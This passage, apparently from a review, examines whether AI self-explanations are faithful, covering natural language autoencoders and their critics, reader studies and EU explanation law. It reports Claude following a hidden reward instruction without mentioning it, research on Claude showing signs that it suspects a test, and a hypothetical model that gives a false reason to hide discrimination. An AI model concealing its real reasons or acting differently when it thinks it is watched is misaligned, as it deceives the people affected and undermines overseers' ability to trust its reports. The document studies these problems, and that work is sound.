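| A particular person, place or other entity | 28% |
| A specific detail | 24% |

Most of the false claims were related to the passage. Claims that appeared at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

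These figures cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. They don't measure how often the verbalizer is right about what the model is planning or why it gives an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the verbalizer's text for its themes, treat it as a source of hypotheses, and confirm those hypotheses by other methods.

### Picking out a state without saying what it does

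Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem lies in the test itself. A description can identify a state, by saying enough to pick it out from others, or characterize it, by saying what it does in the model. In their example, a verbalizer writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those two words may be all that the reconstructor needs to find the right activation. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news does not make the reconstruction worse.

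Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might also lower the score only slightly or not at all. If the new words change the reconstruction, the score depends on whether they move it closer to the original activation, not on whether they are true.

The same could happen with the hiring model. Suppose the verbalizer writes, "An application for an IT job from a disabled candidate; the model is rejecting her because she has too little experience." The first half may identify the activation well enough for a good reconstruction. The applicant cares about the second half, but a high reconstruction score wouldn't show whether it is right. Šekrst and Geld compare this to people's confident but mistaken accounts of their own choices, and to chains of thought that leave out a decisive hint. In each case, the account sounds like a report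 on a process, but nothing ensures that it is accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some connection between the reconstruction score and the truth of the claims. When they deleted individual claims about the input, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the passage did more harm than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that both results are to be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, since true claims are usually the closest.

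### Do the interventions answer the objection?

The rabbit experiment is evidence that a description can be right about what a state does. The verbalizer's text implied that Claude was going to rhyme with "rabbit", and changing that part changed the rhyme about half the time. A critic could say that the edit only pushed Claude towards "mouse", the word the researchers had written into the text.

Another experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the verbalizer's text did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and added the resulting difference to Claude's activation, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no number for Claude to repeat. But the effect is fragile,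 and the researchers note that it doesn't seem to appear in the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits reveal states that affect the output. They deny that the edits support the reconstruction score, because the evidence came from changing Claude's activations and watching what it did. A false description that led to the same reconstruction would have scored just as well. They also think the reward experiment doesn't settle whether the state is a belief about the reward or a representation of the instructions in the prompt.

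They are right about the score. If a description has a good reconstruction score but nobody has tested it by intervening on the model, the rabbit experiment doesn't support it, because that experiment tested a different description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they back up each case study with another method. The company was less careful in its announcement, promising in the subtitle to turn "Claude's thoughts into text".

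The disagreement matters more when no other method is available. Anthropic uses the autoencoders to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the autoencoders' text showed such signs in 16% of cases, though Claude never said it suspected a test. In real conversations on claude.ai, the figure was under 1%. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and more common when they added to Claude's activations a vector associated with being tested.

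Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way under all these conditions, even if Claude had no belief about being tested. Adding the vector doesn't settle the matter, because it changes the activations that the verbalizer reads, so the resulting text could mention a test whether or not Claude uses that information.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that no independent check is available for such beliefs or for concealed aims, the cases where people most need one. This goes too far, because a claim about a belief has consequences that can be tested even though nobody can observe the belief directly. If Claude behaves well in a test because it believes it is being watched, suppressing that state should make it behave differently. Such an experiment might not distinguish the belief from every similar state, but it could show that the description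 is wrong. They ask for tests of this kind when they set out their conditions.

### Changing one claim at a time

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured the gap between identifying a state and describing it correctly. The study used a published autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It gave the reconstructor the verbalizer's text for a conversation and several rival texts, then checked which text produced the activation closest to the original.

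When the rival texts described other conversations, the original text won all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then used rivals in which another model had changed a single claim, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original text won only 60.2% of these comparisons. Guessing would win 50%, and with just 35 conversations the result is compatible with guessing. The error was measured as the angle between the two activations. On average, making one claim false increased it by 0.06 degrees, while rewording the text without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees. A false account in the verbalizer's own words therefore scored better on average than a true account in different words.

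The test assumes that the verbalizer's original text was true, but we know that many of its claims aren't. If the original contained a false claim where the edit was made, there would be no reason to expect it to beat the edited version. The study also tested only claims about the conversation. The reconstructor might be more or less accurate on claims about what the model intends.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. It changed 1,517 specific claims in a Qwen autoencoder's texts, one at a time, and found that the reconstruction noticeably depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. The reconstructions held up when Dingeto paraphrased the texts but collapsed when the words that carried the content were hidden. They therefore seem to depend mostly on the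 general topic of the text.

Dingeto also trained autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace descriptions, where the exact content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false words. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer could make little use of these codes. There is less sign of private codes in realistic settings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase their texts or translate them into French with only a small loss in reconstruction quality, and Denamganaï found that the Qwen reconstructor worked almost as well from another model's wording as from the verbalizer's.

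### Carthage, and a warm start made of falsehoods

The verbalizer learns how to write from Claude's guesses, so errors in them might survive in the finished autoencoder. Zhang and Turner tested this by training several autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the guesses. The one with an ordinary warm start reached an FVE of 0.70.

For another, they added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The demand comes from the Roman senator Cato, and there is no reason to think it describes Qwen's activations. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with the sentence, but it disappeared completely within the first eighth of training. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information and used up space in texts limited to 150 tokens.

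Zhang and Turner then made the sentiment harder to remove. They told Claude to work a love of Carthage into its guesses, which produced lines comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. Training removed nearly all of this too. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned Carthage, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city.

For the warm start in the most important experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to write statements that were related to each passage but untrue. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. After training, they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the claims in 1,000 descriptions from each autoencoder. They call a claim plausible if it is true of the passage or of the world, whether or not a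 reader would find it convincing.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstructing activations, although one made plausible claims about ten times as often. Training made the false one slightly more truthful and the ordinary one much less truthful. Training removed the praise of Carthage because it didn't help the reconstructor, but kept false claims that helped or at least did no harm. Šekrst and Geld's argument predicts this.

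Zhang and Turner suggest two ways false text could lead to a good reconstruction. First, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when the rest of its guess was false, and that word may be most of what the reconstructor needs. In a side experiment, they kept only the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the end of the passage, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the falsehoods may follow a pattern. If Claude makes one kind of false statement about cooking and another about history, a reconstructor can learn to infer the topic from the kind of statement.

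The study used only one small, dated model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for that model. Even the ordinary autoencoder was right far less often than Anthropic's version for Opus 4.6, which had a lower FVE of 0.61. This suggests that better reconstruction doesn't mean more accurate text, though the models and judging methods differed. The plausibility figures depend on a single AI judge, and Zhang and Turner don't report checking its verdicts against people's.

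They also avoid calling the implausible claims false descriptions of Qwen's state. A claim that is wrong about a passage can still be right about the model if the model misread the passage. Such misreadings are unlikely to explain many of the claims, but nobody has an independent record of Qwen's states to check them against. The experiment shows that a high FVE doesn't guarantee an accurate description, but not that larger autoencoders with an ordinary warm start are as unreliable as this one.

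### Three conditions for accepting the text as an explanation

Šekrst and Geld would still use natural language autoencoders, but they propose three conditions for treating the text as an explanation.

The first is independence. Some experiment must be able to prove the description wrong, and the verbalizer must not have been able to adapt to that experiment during training. Šekrst and Geld suggest sampling claims about what states do and testing them by changing the model's activations. To test one claim, a researcher would edit it and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, as in the rabbit experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim implies.

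The second is reference, which means that the text must be about the state and not just partly caused by it. The verbalizer's prompt, Claude's guesses and the penalty on changes of style also affect the text, so any of them could be the reason for a particular phrase. Šekrst and Geld want reports to put the words that identify a state and the words that characterize it in separate fields, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. This may be hard in practice, because a phrase like "planning to rhyme with rabbit" characterizes the state but probably also helps the reconstructor to identify it.

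The third is stakes. The evidence should be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. A researcher who is only looking for ideas can work with untested text, as long as its error rate is known. Before recording a claim about what a state does, an auditor should confirm it by intervening on that state. Šekrst and Geld also want developers to publish how often the verbalizer is wrong about things people can check, and to treat that rate as the minimum for things people can't check. This is a sensible precaution, but the actual rate for those things could be lower, because nobody knows whether the verbalizer makes more mistakes about a model's reasoning than about the model's input text.

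Under these conditions, an engineer could use the verbalizer's text to decide where to look in the hiring model. But before telling the applicant that the model rejected her for lack of experience, the company would have to test that claim by intervening on the model. It would also have to test whether her disability affected the decision, even if the text never mentioned it.

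## What readers understand from a model's written reasoning

Even an account that passes these tests won't help the applicant if she draws the wrong conclusions from it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked readers which earlier sentence in a chain of thought had affected a later one, and checked the answers by deleting sentences.

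### Finding the sentence that mattered

Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved 15 school maths problems, which were easy enough that both got them all right. The researchers split each chain of thought into sentences. They then deleted one sentence, kept the others, and had the model write a later sentence again. The software always chose the most probable token, so only the deletion could change the result. By their definition, an earlier sentence s_c affects a later sentence sₜ if

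M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c),

where q is the maths problem, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another model rated how similar they were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

Eighty people took the test, all native English speakers with a university degree. In each of 50 questions, they read a chain of thought up to a target sentence, then tried to pick the one of four earlier sentences whose deletion changed the target. As a hint, they also saw how the changed target began.

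On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct for only 40% of those questions.

In one problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each but pays only 60% of the price for every second glass. DeepSeek-R1 correctly works out that he owes $64, then writes, "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the words "Okay, let's see" at the beginning of the reasoning. Without them, the model stated the total cost instead. At least half of the participants thought the question depended on the step that calculates the reduced price of $3.

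The participants seem to have read the text as they would read a person's reasoning, in which a doubt is usually about a particular step. They scored only 20.9% on Qwen's chains of thought, compared with 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's. The Qwen score was below chance, which suggests that readers had a definite but mistaken idea of how the sentences fitted together.

Some of the mistakes are less serious than the scores imply. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by 4 to get Charleston's. At least half of the participants chose the earlier sentence that says Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The test counted this as wrong because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. These readers may well have identified a fact that the model used, but they chose the first mention of it instead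 of the repetition.

The study also didn't measure whether deletions changed the final answer, and a deletion can change the next sentence without changing the answer. The results therefore show that readers can't tell what the wording of a step depends on, at least in simple maths, but readers may still be able to tell which facts decided an application.

Still, most readers in the study chose something else as the decisive influence, even though the real one was in the text. The hint test, in which models often left the decisive influence out of the text, can't detect this problem. Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate a chain of thought by experiment instead of taking it at face value.

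### What people ask when they ask why

Some definitions of explanation start from the person who receives it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to one another.

His main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

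The same applies to a model's output. In the experiment described earlier, Claude completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". That one word has different explanations under different contrasts:

- Why "Austin" and not "Sacramento"? Because the prompt mentions Dallas, which is in Texas.
- Why "Austin" and not "Texas"? Because the prompt asks for a capital.

The researchers' interventions support both answers, but neither answers the other question. For example, the fact that Dallas is in Texas doesn't explain why Claude names the state's capital rather than the state.

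People also select causes, partly based on what seems abnormal to them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that breaking an ethical or social norm can make an event seem abnormal. If the applicant's disability and her short experience had contributed equally to her rejection, most people would therefore probably name the disability first.

Explanation is also social, in that a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. Miller therefore distinguishes between finding causes, as researchers do with an attribution graph, and explaining them to someone, which requires working out what that person wants to know.

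Finally, people want causes rather than probabilities. If the company tells the applicant that the model rejects 80% of applications like hers, she will ask why. If the random draw in sampling decided the output, she would probably find "it was chance" unsatisfying even though it was true, and the company would be tempted to offer her a cause instead.

Miller's findings describe the explanations people request and accept, which are not always the ones that would inform them. He recognises that the explainer and the listener may have different aims. He writes that if designers want people to trust their system, an explanation that is more convincing but less likely to be true may serve their purpose better. That might be harmless when a system recommends a film, but in a dispute over a rejected application it would help the company at the applicant's expense.

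### Understanding or approval

Páez also makes the audience part of the definition, but he sets a stricter goal. An explanation should produce understanding of the model itself. Like Fleisher, he allows some falsehood. His example is a subway map, which distorts the distances between stations but must show the right lines, stations and intersections. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough", and whether one is true enough depends on what people use it for. A simplified account of a model must therefore fit the model, indicate where it stops being reliable, and suit the knowledge and time of the people who will use it.

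Knowing a cause isn't enough for understanding. Someone may have heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet but have no idea how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the temperature. Páez thinks such a person knows why the earth is warming without understanding it.

He also doubts that people can gain this understanding just by changing a model's inputs and watching the outputs. The patterns they notice may fail in new cases, and they can't tell when without some grasp of how the model works. He therefore disagrees with those who judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's answers. His standard is hard to meet for a language model, because most people can't inspect its workings and must rely on text that they may misread. He also worries that explanations of only inputs and outputs are easier to tailor to what users expect.

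Herman's main worry in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) is that an explanation can give up some faithfulness to the model to suit the user's knowledge or preferences. Herman calls such an explanation persuasive, and calls one that is as faithful as its form allows descriptive. Even shortening an explanation so that people can follow it counts as persuasion, so persuasion isn't always wrong.

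Judging explanations by how people react to them can reward inaccurate ones. People understand and trust a model more readily when it matches their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score higher by fitting them and describing the model less accurately. Researchers then publish and build on the highest-scoring methods, so the bias can grow without anyone intending it.

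One of the two remedies Herman suggests is to work in two steps. Researchers first produce the most faithful explanation they can in a readable form, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep. They then adapt it for people, perhaps by cutting the tree to 10 levels. Because they still have the faithful version, they can measure how much faithfulness the adaptation lost.

The other is to make the concession to the user explicit. When choosing an explanation, researchers would add a term to the quantity they minimise:

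C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²,

summed over a set of cases. C is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the user trusts their own judgement. If a recruiter is sure that only experience matters, an explanation that reveals the role of disability pays a large penalty. Written down like this, the penalty is at least visible, and researchers can set it to zero.

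A language model's explanation of its own answer usually involves neither remedy. Developers train models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. The resulting explanations match what readers prefer, and there is no faithful version to compare them with.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how a model's written explanations affect people's judgement in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people in the United States difficult factual questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer and were not presented as accounts of how the model had reached it.

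Explanations raised the share of people who agreed with an answer from 67.2% to 78.2% when the answer was right, and from 78.2% to 82.8% when it was wrong. Agreement was higher for wrong answers because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Miller describes explanation as part of a conversation, but here explanations made people less inclined to continue it. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% of people who saw no explanation said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who saw one.

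Links to sources had a better effect. When shown without an explanation, they raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, although 189 participants never opened a link. The sources were mostly accurate, so less reliable ones might not help.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. The researchers recruited 125 people who had finished high school and divided them into five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most participants to solve.

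| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments lead people to trust wrong answers, but their figures support this only weakly. Seeing the chain of thought made people accept more right answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

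One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, close to the rise Kim and colleagues found in their larger study. Arguments for and against the answer lowered it by about seven points. The group given arguments on both sides was the only one that clearly did better than the first group on both right and wrong answers, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could account for a difference of this size.

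The researchers also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of the chains of thought, the lowest share, and for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those arguments after DeepSeek-R1 gave its answer, and had played no part in producing that answer. A developer who chose explanations by such ratings would pick the one-sided arguments, which is the mistake Herman warned about.

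### Prose that is hard to follow

Some text from language models may also be too hard to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, programming sessions and essays from 14 models. Nine were recent and at or near the frontier, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. They then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading.

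One such feature is a stack of nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator", where readers have to work out which words belong together. Others are nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and lifeless subjects given verbs that normally describe living things, as when a conversation "is eating its own tail". The researchers also counted pairs of words that never occurred together in a large collection of ordinary text, and measured the distance between words that depend on each other.

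All nine recent models used rare word combinations and inanimate grammatical subjects more often than people did in similar writing. Most also strung more nouns together and put related words farther apart.

To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. The meaning stays roughly the same while the wording changes, so a feature that disappears was probably not necessary to make the point. Most of the difficult features became rarer, though several changed less in essays than in chats and programming sessions. Translation software favours common phrases, so it might make these features rarer in any text, but most of the small models' output changed least. The exception was a version of Olmo trained to reason, which resembled the frontier models.

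The researchers suspect that this style comes from training that rewards correct answers in maths and programming, where nobody has to understand the text and brevity saves computation. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn structured data into English sentences. When they penalised length, the model learned to prefer the shorter of two correct wordings, for example by leaving out an optional "that". It also did this in some similar constructions it had not trained on. It did so in only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when the training omitted a safeguard that keeps a model close to its original style. The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it produced the style of the large commercial models.

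No readers took part in the study, so it measured features that usually make text difficult, not the difficulty itself. By contrast, *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) applied standard readability formulas to text from six models and found that human writing was more complex. Both results can be correct, because such formulas depend on things like sentence and word length, so a stack of short, familiar nouns scores as easy.

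The texts did not explain the models' own decisions, but a model that writes this way in a chat may well do so when it explains itself. Developers can probably improve the style, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features. Clearer prose would help the applicant follow an accurate explanation, but it would also make an inaccurate one more convincing.

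### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) accept that self-explanations are highly plausible and that their faithfulness is doubtful. They want researchers to also judge an explanation by whether it is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action.

The paper reports no experiments, but it suggests some. Non-experts could judge how useful explanations are for their own tasks. Researchers could also count how many of people's decisions are right, and how many do harm, with and without explanations. Only the comparison of decisions is a sound test, because people's opinion of an explanation can't show whether it is useful. Kim and colleagues had asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how actionable Theta's responses were, and participants felt just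 as ready to act on wrong answers as on right ones. An explanation raised the average rating from 2.56 to 5.14 when the answer was right, and from 2.91 to 5.32 when it was wrong.

The proposal also contains a tension. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that actionability can't replace faithfulness, because people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they recommend that people who make important decisions treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, rather than as faithful accounts of how the model reached its conclusion, and they argue that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. If an explanation must be faithful to be safe to act on, and nobody can test whether it is faithful, then people can't establish that it is safe.

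Most of the tension disappears once we ask which claims a person is relying on. In one of their examples, a model gives a doctor the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses, and the doctor decides. She relies on claims about the patient, which she can check, so it doesn't matter whether the text describes the model's computation. The arguments for and against an answer in Palod and colleagues' study worked the same way, since they made no claim about how DeepSeek-R1 had solved the problem.

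An unfaithful explanation can still help readers judge an answer. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Its explanation gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of South America as about 430 million, which would put Brazil's share at about half. Readers could see that these figures contradicted the answer without knowing what had caused it. Across all the wrong answers with explanations, 69.7% of people agreed with the answer when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. People can also learn from an unfaithful explanation, as a child could learn to add from Claude's account of carrying the 1.

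These uses depend on a reader who can check what the text says about the world. They don't extend to an engineer who wants to repair the model, because she relies on what the text says about the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues also hope that self-explanations will help people contest automated decisions, which requires faithfulness just as much.

Suppose the hiring model turned the applicant down because of her disability, but its explanation was that she lacked the required years of experience. A recruiter could still use that explanation to check whether the company had a legitimate ground for rejecting her. But if the applicant believed it, she might never complain about the discrimination.

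## What European law counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, may give people a right to an explanation when an automated system turns them down for a loan or a job. The right applies when a system makes a decision about someone without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the regulation doesn't define that phrase.

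### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, clarified their meaning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. The dispute began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by the company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy.

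Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the credit check. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting", but the judges found that this didn't let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The information it gave her also seems to have been wrong, since it showed that she had very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

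CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She challenged the refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert. In the expert's view, CK should receive at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
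- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much the GDPR requires.

### What makes information meaningful

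The CJEU began by comparing translations of the regulation. The Dutch version requires useful information and the Romanian version requires relevant information. The English word "meaningful" can refer to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The court treated these meanings as complementary and took all of them into account.

The court then reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision, as the GDPR allows, unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. The phrase "actually applied" amounts to a requirement that the explanation be faithful, because a convincing account of some other procedure wouldn't meet it.

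The court ruled that a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore have handed over its whole formula without explaining the score. A printout of a language model's weights and activations would fail for the same reason. But the court also ruled that complexity doesn't release a company from its duty to explain, so a bank can't defend itself by saying that nobody can read the weights.

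An explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used. For profiles like CK's, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual, which tells the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. For example, CK might have learned that she would have passed the check if she had lived at her address for two more years. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether such information would be enough in her case.

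The Vienna court had also asked whether information is meaningful only if it lets CK verify that the decision was based on it. The CJEU did not include this condition in its answer. She can check that her personal data are correct, and the company must explain why the rating it reported to her differed from the one behind the refusal. The law requires the explanation to be faithful, but it doesn't guarantee her a way to check that it is.

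### When a company claims a trade secret

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a country to decide the outcome in advance for every case. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's data.

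An authority may therefore see a formula that CK never sees. This would let it compare the company's explanation with the procedure the company used, which she can't do herself.

### Who can ask under the AI Act

If an employee makes the final decision, a company can argue that the GDPR right doesn't apply because the decision wasn't fully automated. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains a second right that also covers decisions in which people take part. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* contains the current text.

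People can ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on output from a high-risk system. The decision must have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, except those in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems used in employment and, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, says in its summary of draft European Commission guidelines that a system stays on the list even if a person is involved.

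The person must ask the deployer, the organisation that used the system. A rejected job applicant would ask the employer, even if another company had developed the model. The deployer has to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

EU or national law can make exceptions to the Article 86 right to an explanation. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it adds little or nothing when the GDPR right covers a decision.

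### When Article 86 takes effect

The AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. It did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so people might already be able to use that article's right to an explanation.

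They probably can't, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists this rule, too, under 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the postponement as covering the classification rule and "the corresponding obligations". These guidelines are not binding, and neither they nor the Omnibus mentions Article 86 by name.

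Another provision refers to the same date. If a high-risk system was in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. This would exclude every system that companies use today, some of them possibly for years. A bank that introduces a system in November 2027 and never significantly changes it might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change, but the Omnibus doesn't settle this.

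The GDPR right has no such delay. For now, it is the one that people can rely on.

### Standards that separate clear from correct

Technical standards also describe what an explanation should achieve, although nobody can enforce them in the way CK could enforce the GDPR. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a report by NIST (2021), proposed four principles for explainable AI systems:

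- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes.
- Meaningful: the individual user can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the process that generated the output.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

NIST uses "meaningful" to mean only that the user understands the explanation. The CJEU used the same word for a right that requires an explanation to be intelligible and to accurately describe the procedure. A company that reported only that users found its explanations meaningful could satisfy NIST's second principle and still break European law.

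The fourth principle is more about the system than its explanations. A model would violate it by recommending that a loan be refused after reading an application in a language it handles badly, even if it explained the refusal perfectly.

The international specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025) describes methods for explaining the behaviour, outputs and results of AI systems in ways that meet the objectives of stakeholders, including researchers, companies and policy makers. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, it makes explainability depend on the audience.

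### A bank whose model recommends refusals

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend whether to approve them. A woman who earns €2,000 a month and owes €9,000 applies for a loan. She writes that a gap in her income was due to four months of sick leave after an operation. The model recommends refusal, and a loan officer follows the recommendation.

The bank then runs each of three versions of her application 100 times. The model recommends refusal:

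- 94 times for the original application
- 12 times without the sentence about sick leave
- 9 times with a debt of €5,000 instead of €9,000

Both the debt and the sick leave therefore mattered. The sick leave could make the refusal unlawful, because the GDPR forbids fully automated decisions based on health data, with narrow exceptions.

Whether the decision counts as fully automated depends on how the officer reviews it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If the same reasoning applies within one bank, the applicant keeps her GDPR right when the officer approves nearly every recommendation. If the officer really reconsiders each case, the applicant may have to rely on Article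 86 of the AI Act instead.

The bank could offer her the model's self-explanation, a set of counterfactuals or a circuit trace. The assessments below are analysis, not settled law, and a court could disagree with any of them.

| Test | Self-explanation | Counterfactuals | Circuit trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Only if it names the data that mattered | Probably, if they include the sick leave | No |
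| Article 86 | Not on its own | Only together with the officer's role | No |
| NIST: meaningful | Yes | Yes | Not to the applicant |
| NIST: explanation accuracy | No, since it omits the sick leave | In part | For the steps that experiments confirm |

When asked for its reasons, the model writes that a debt of €9,000 is too high for someone who earns €2,000 a month. This self-explanation is short, clear and partly true, but it omits the model's use of the applicant's sick leave. It therefore fails the CJEU's requirement that she can understand which of her data the system used. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting had a similar fault, since it sounded like an account of the procedure but didn't explain the result.

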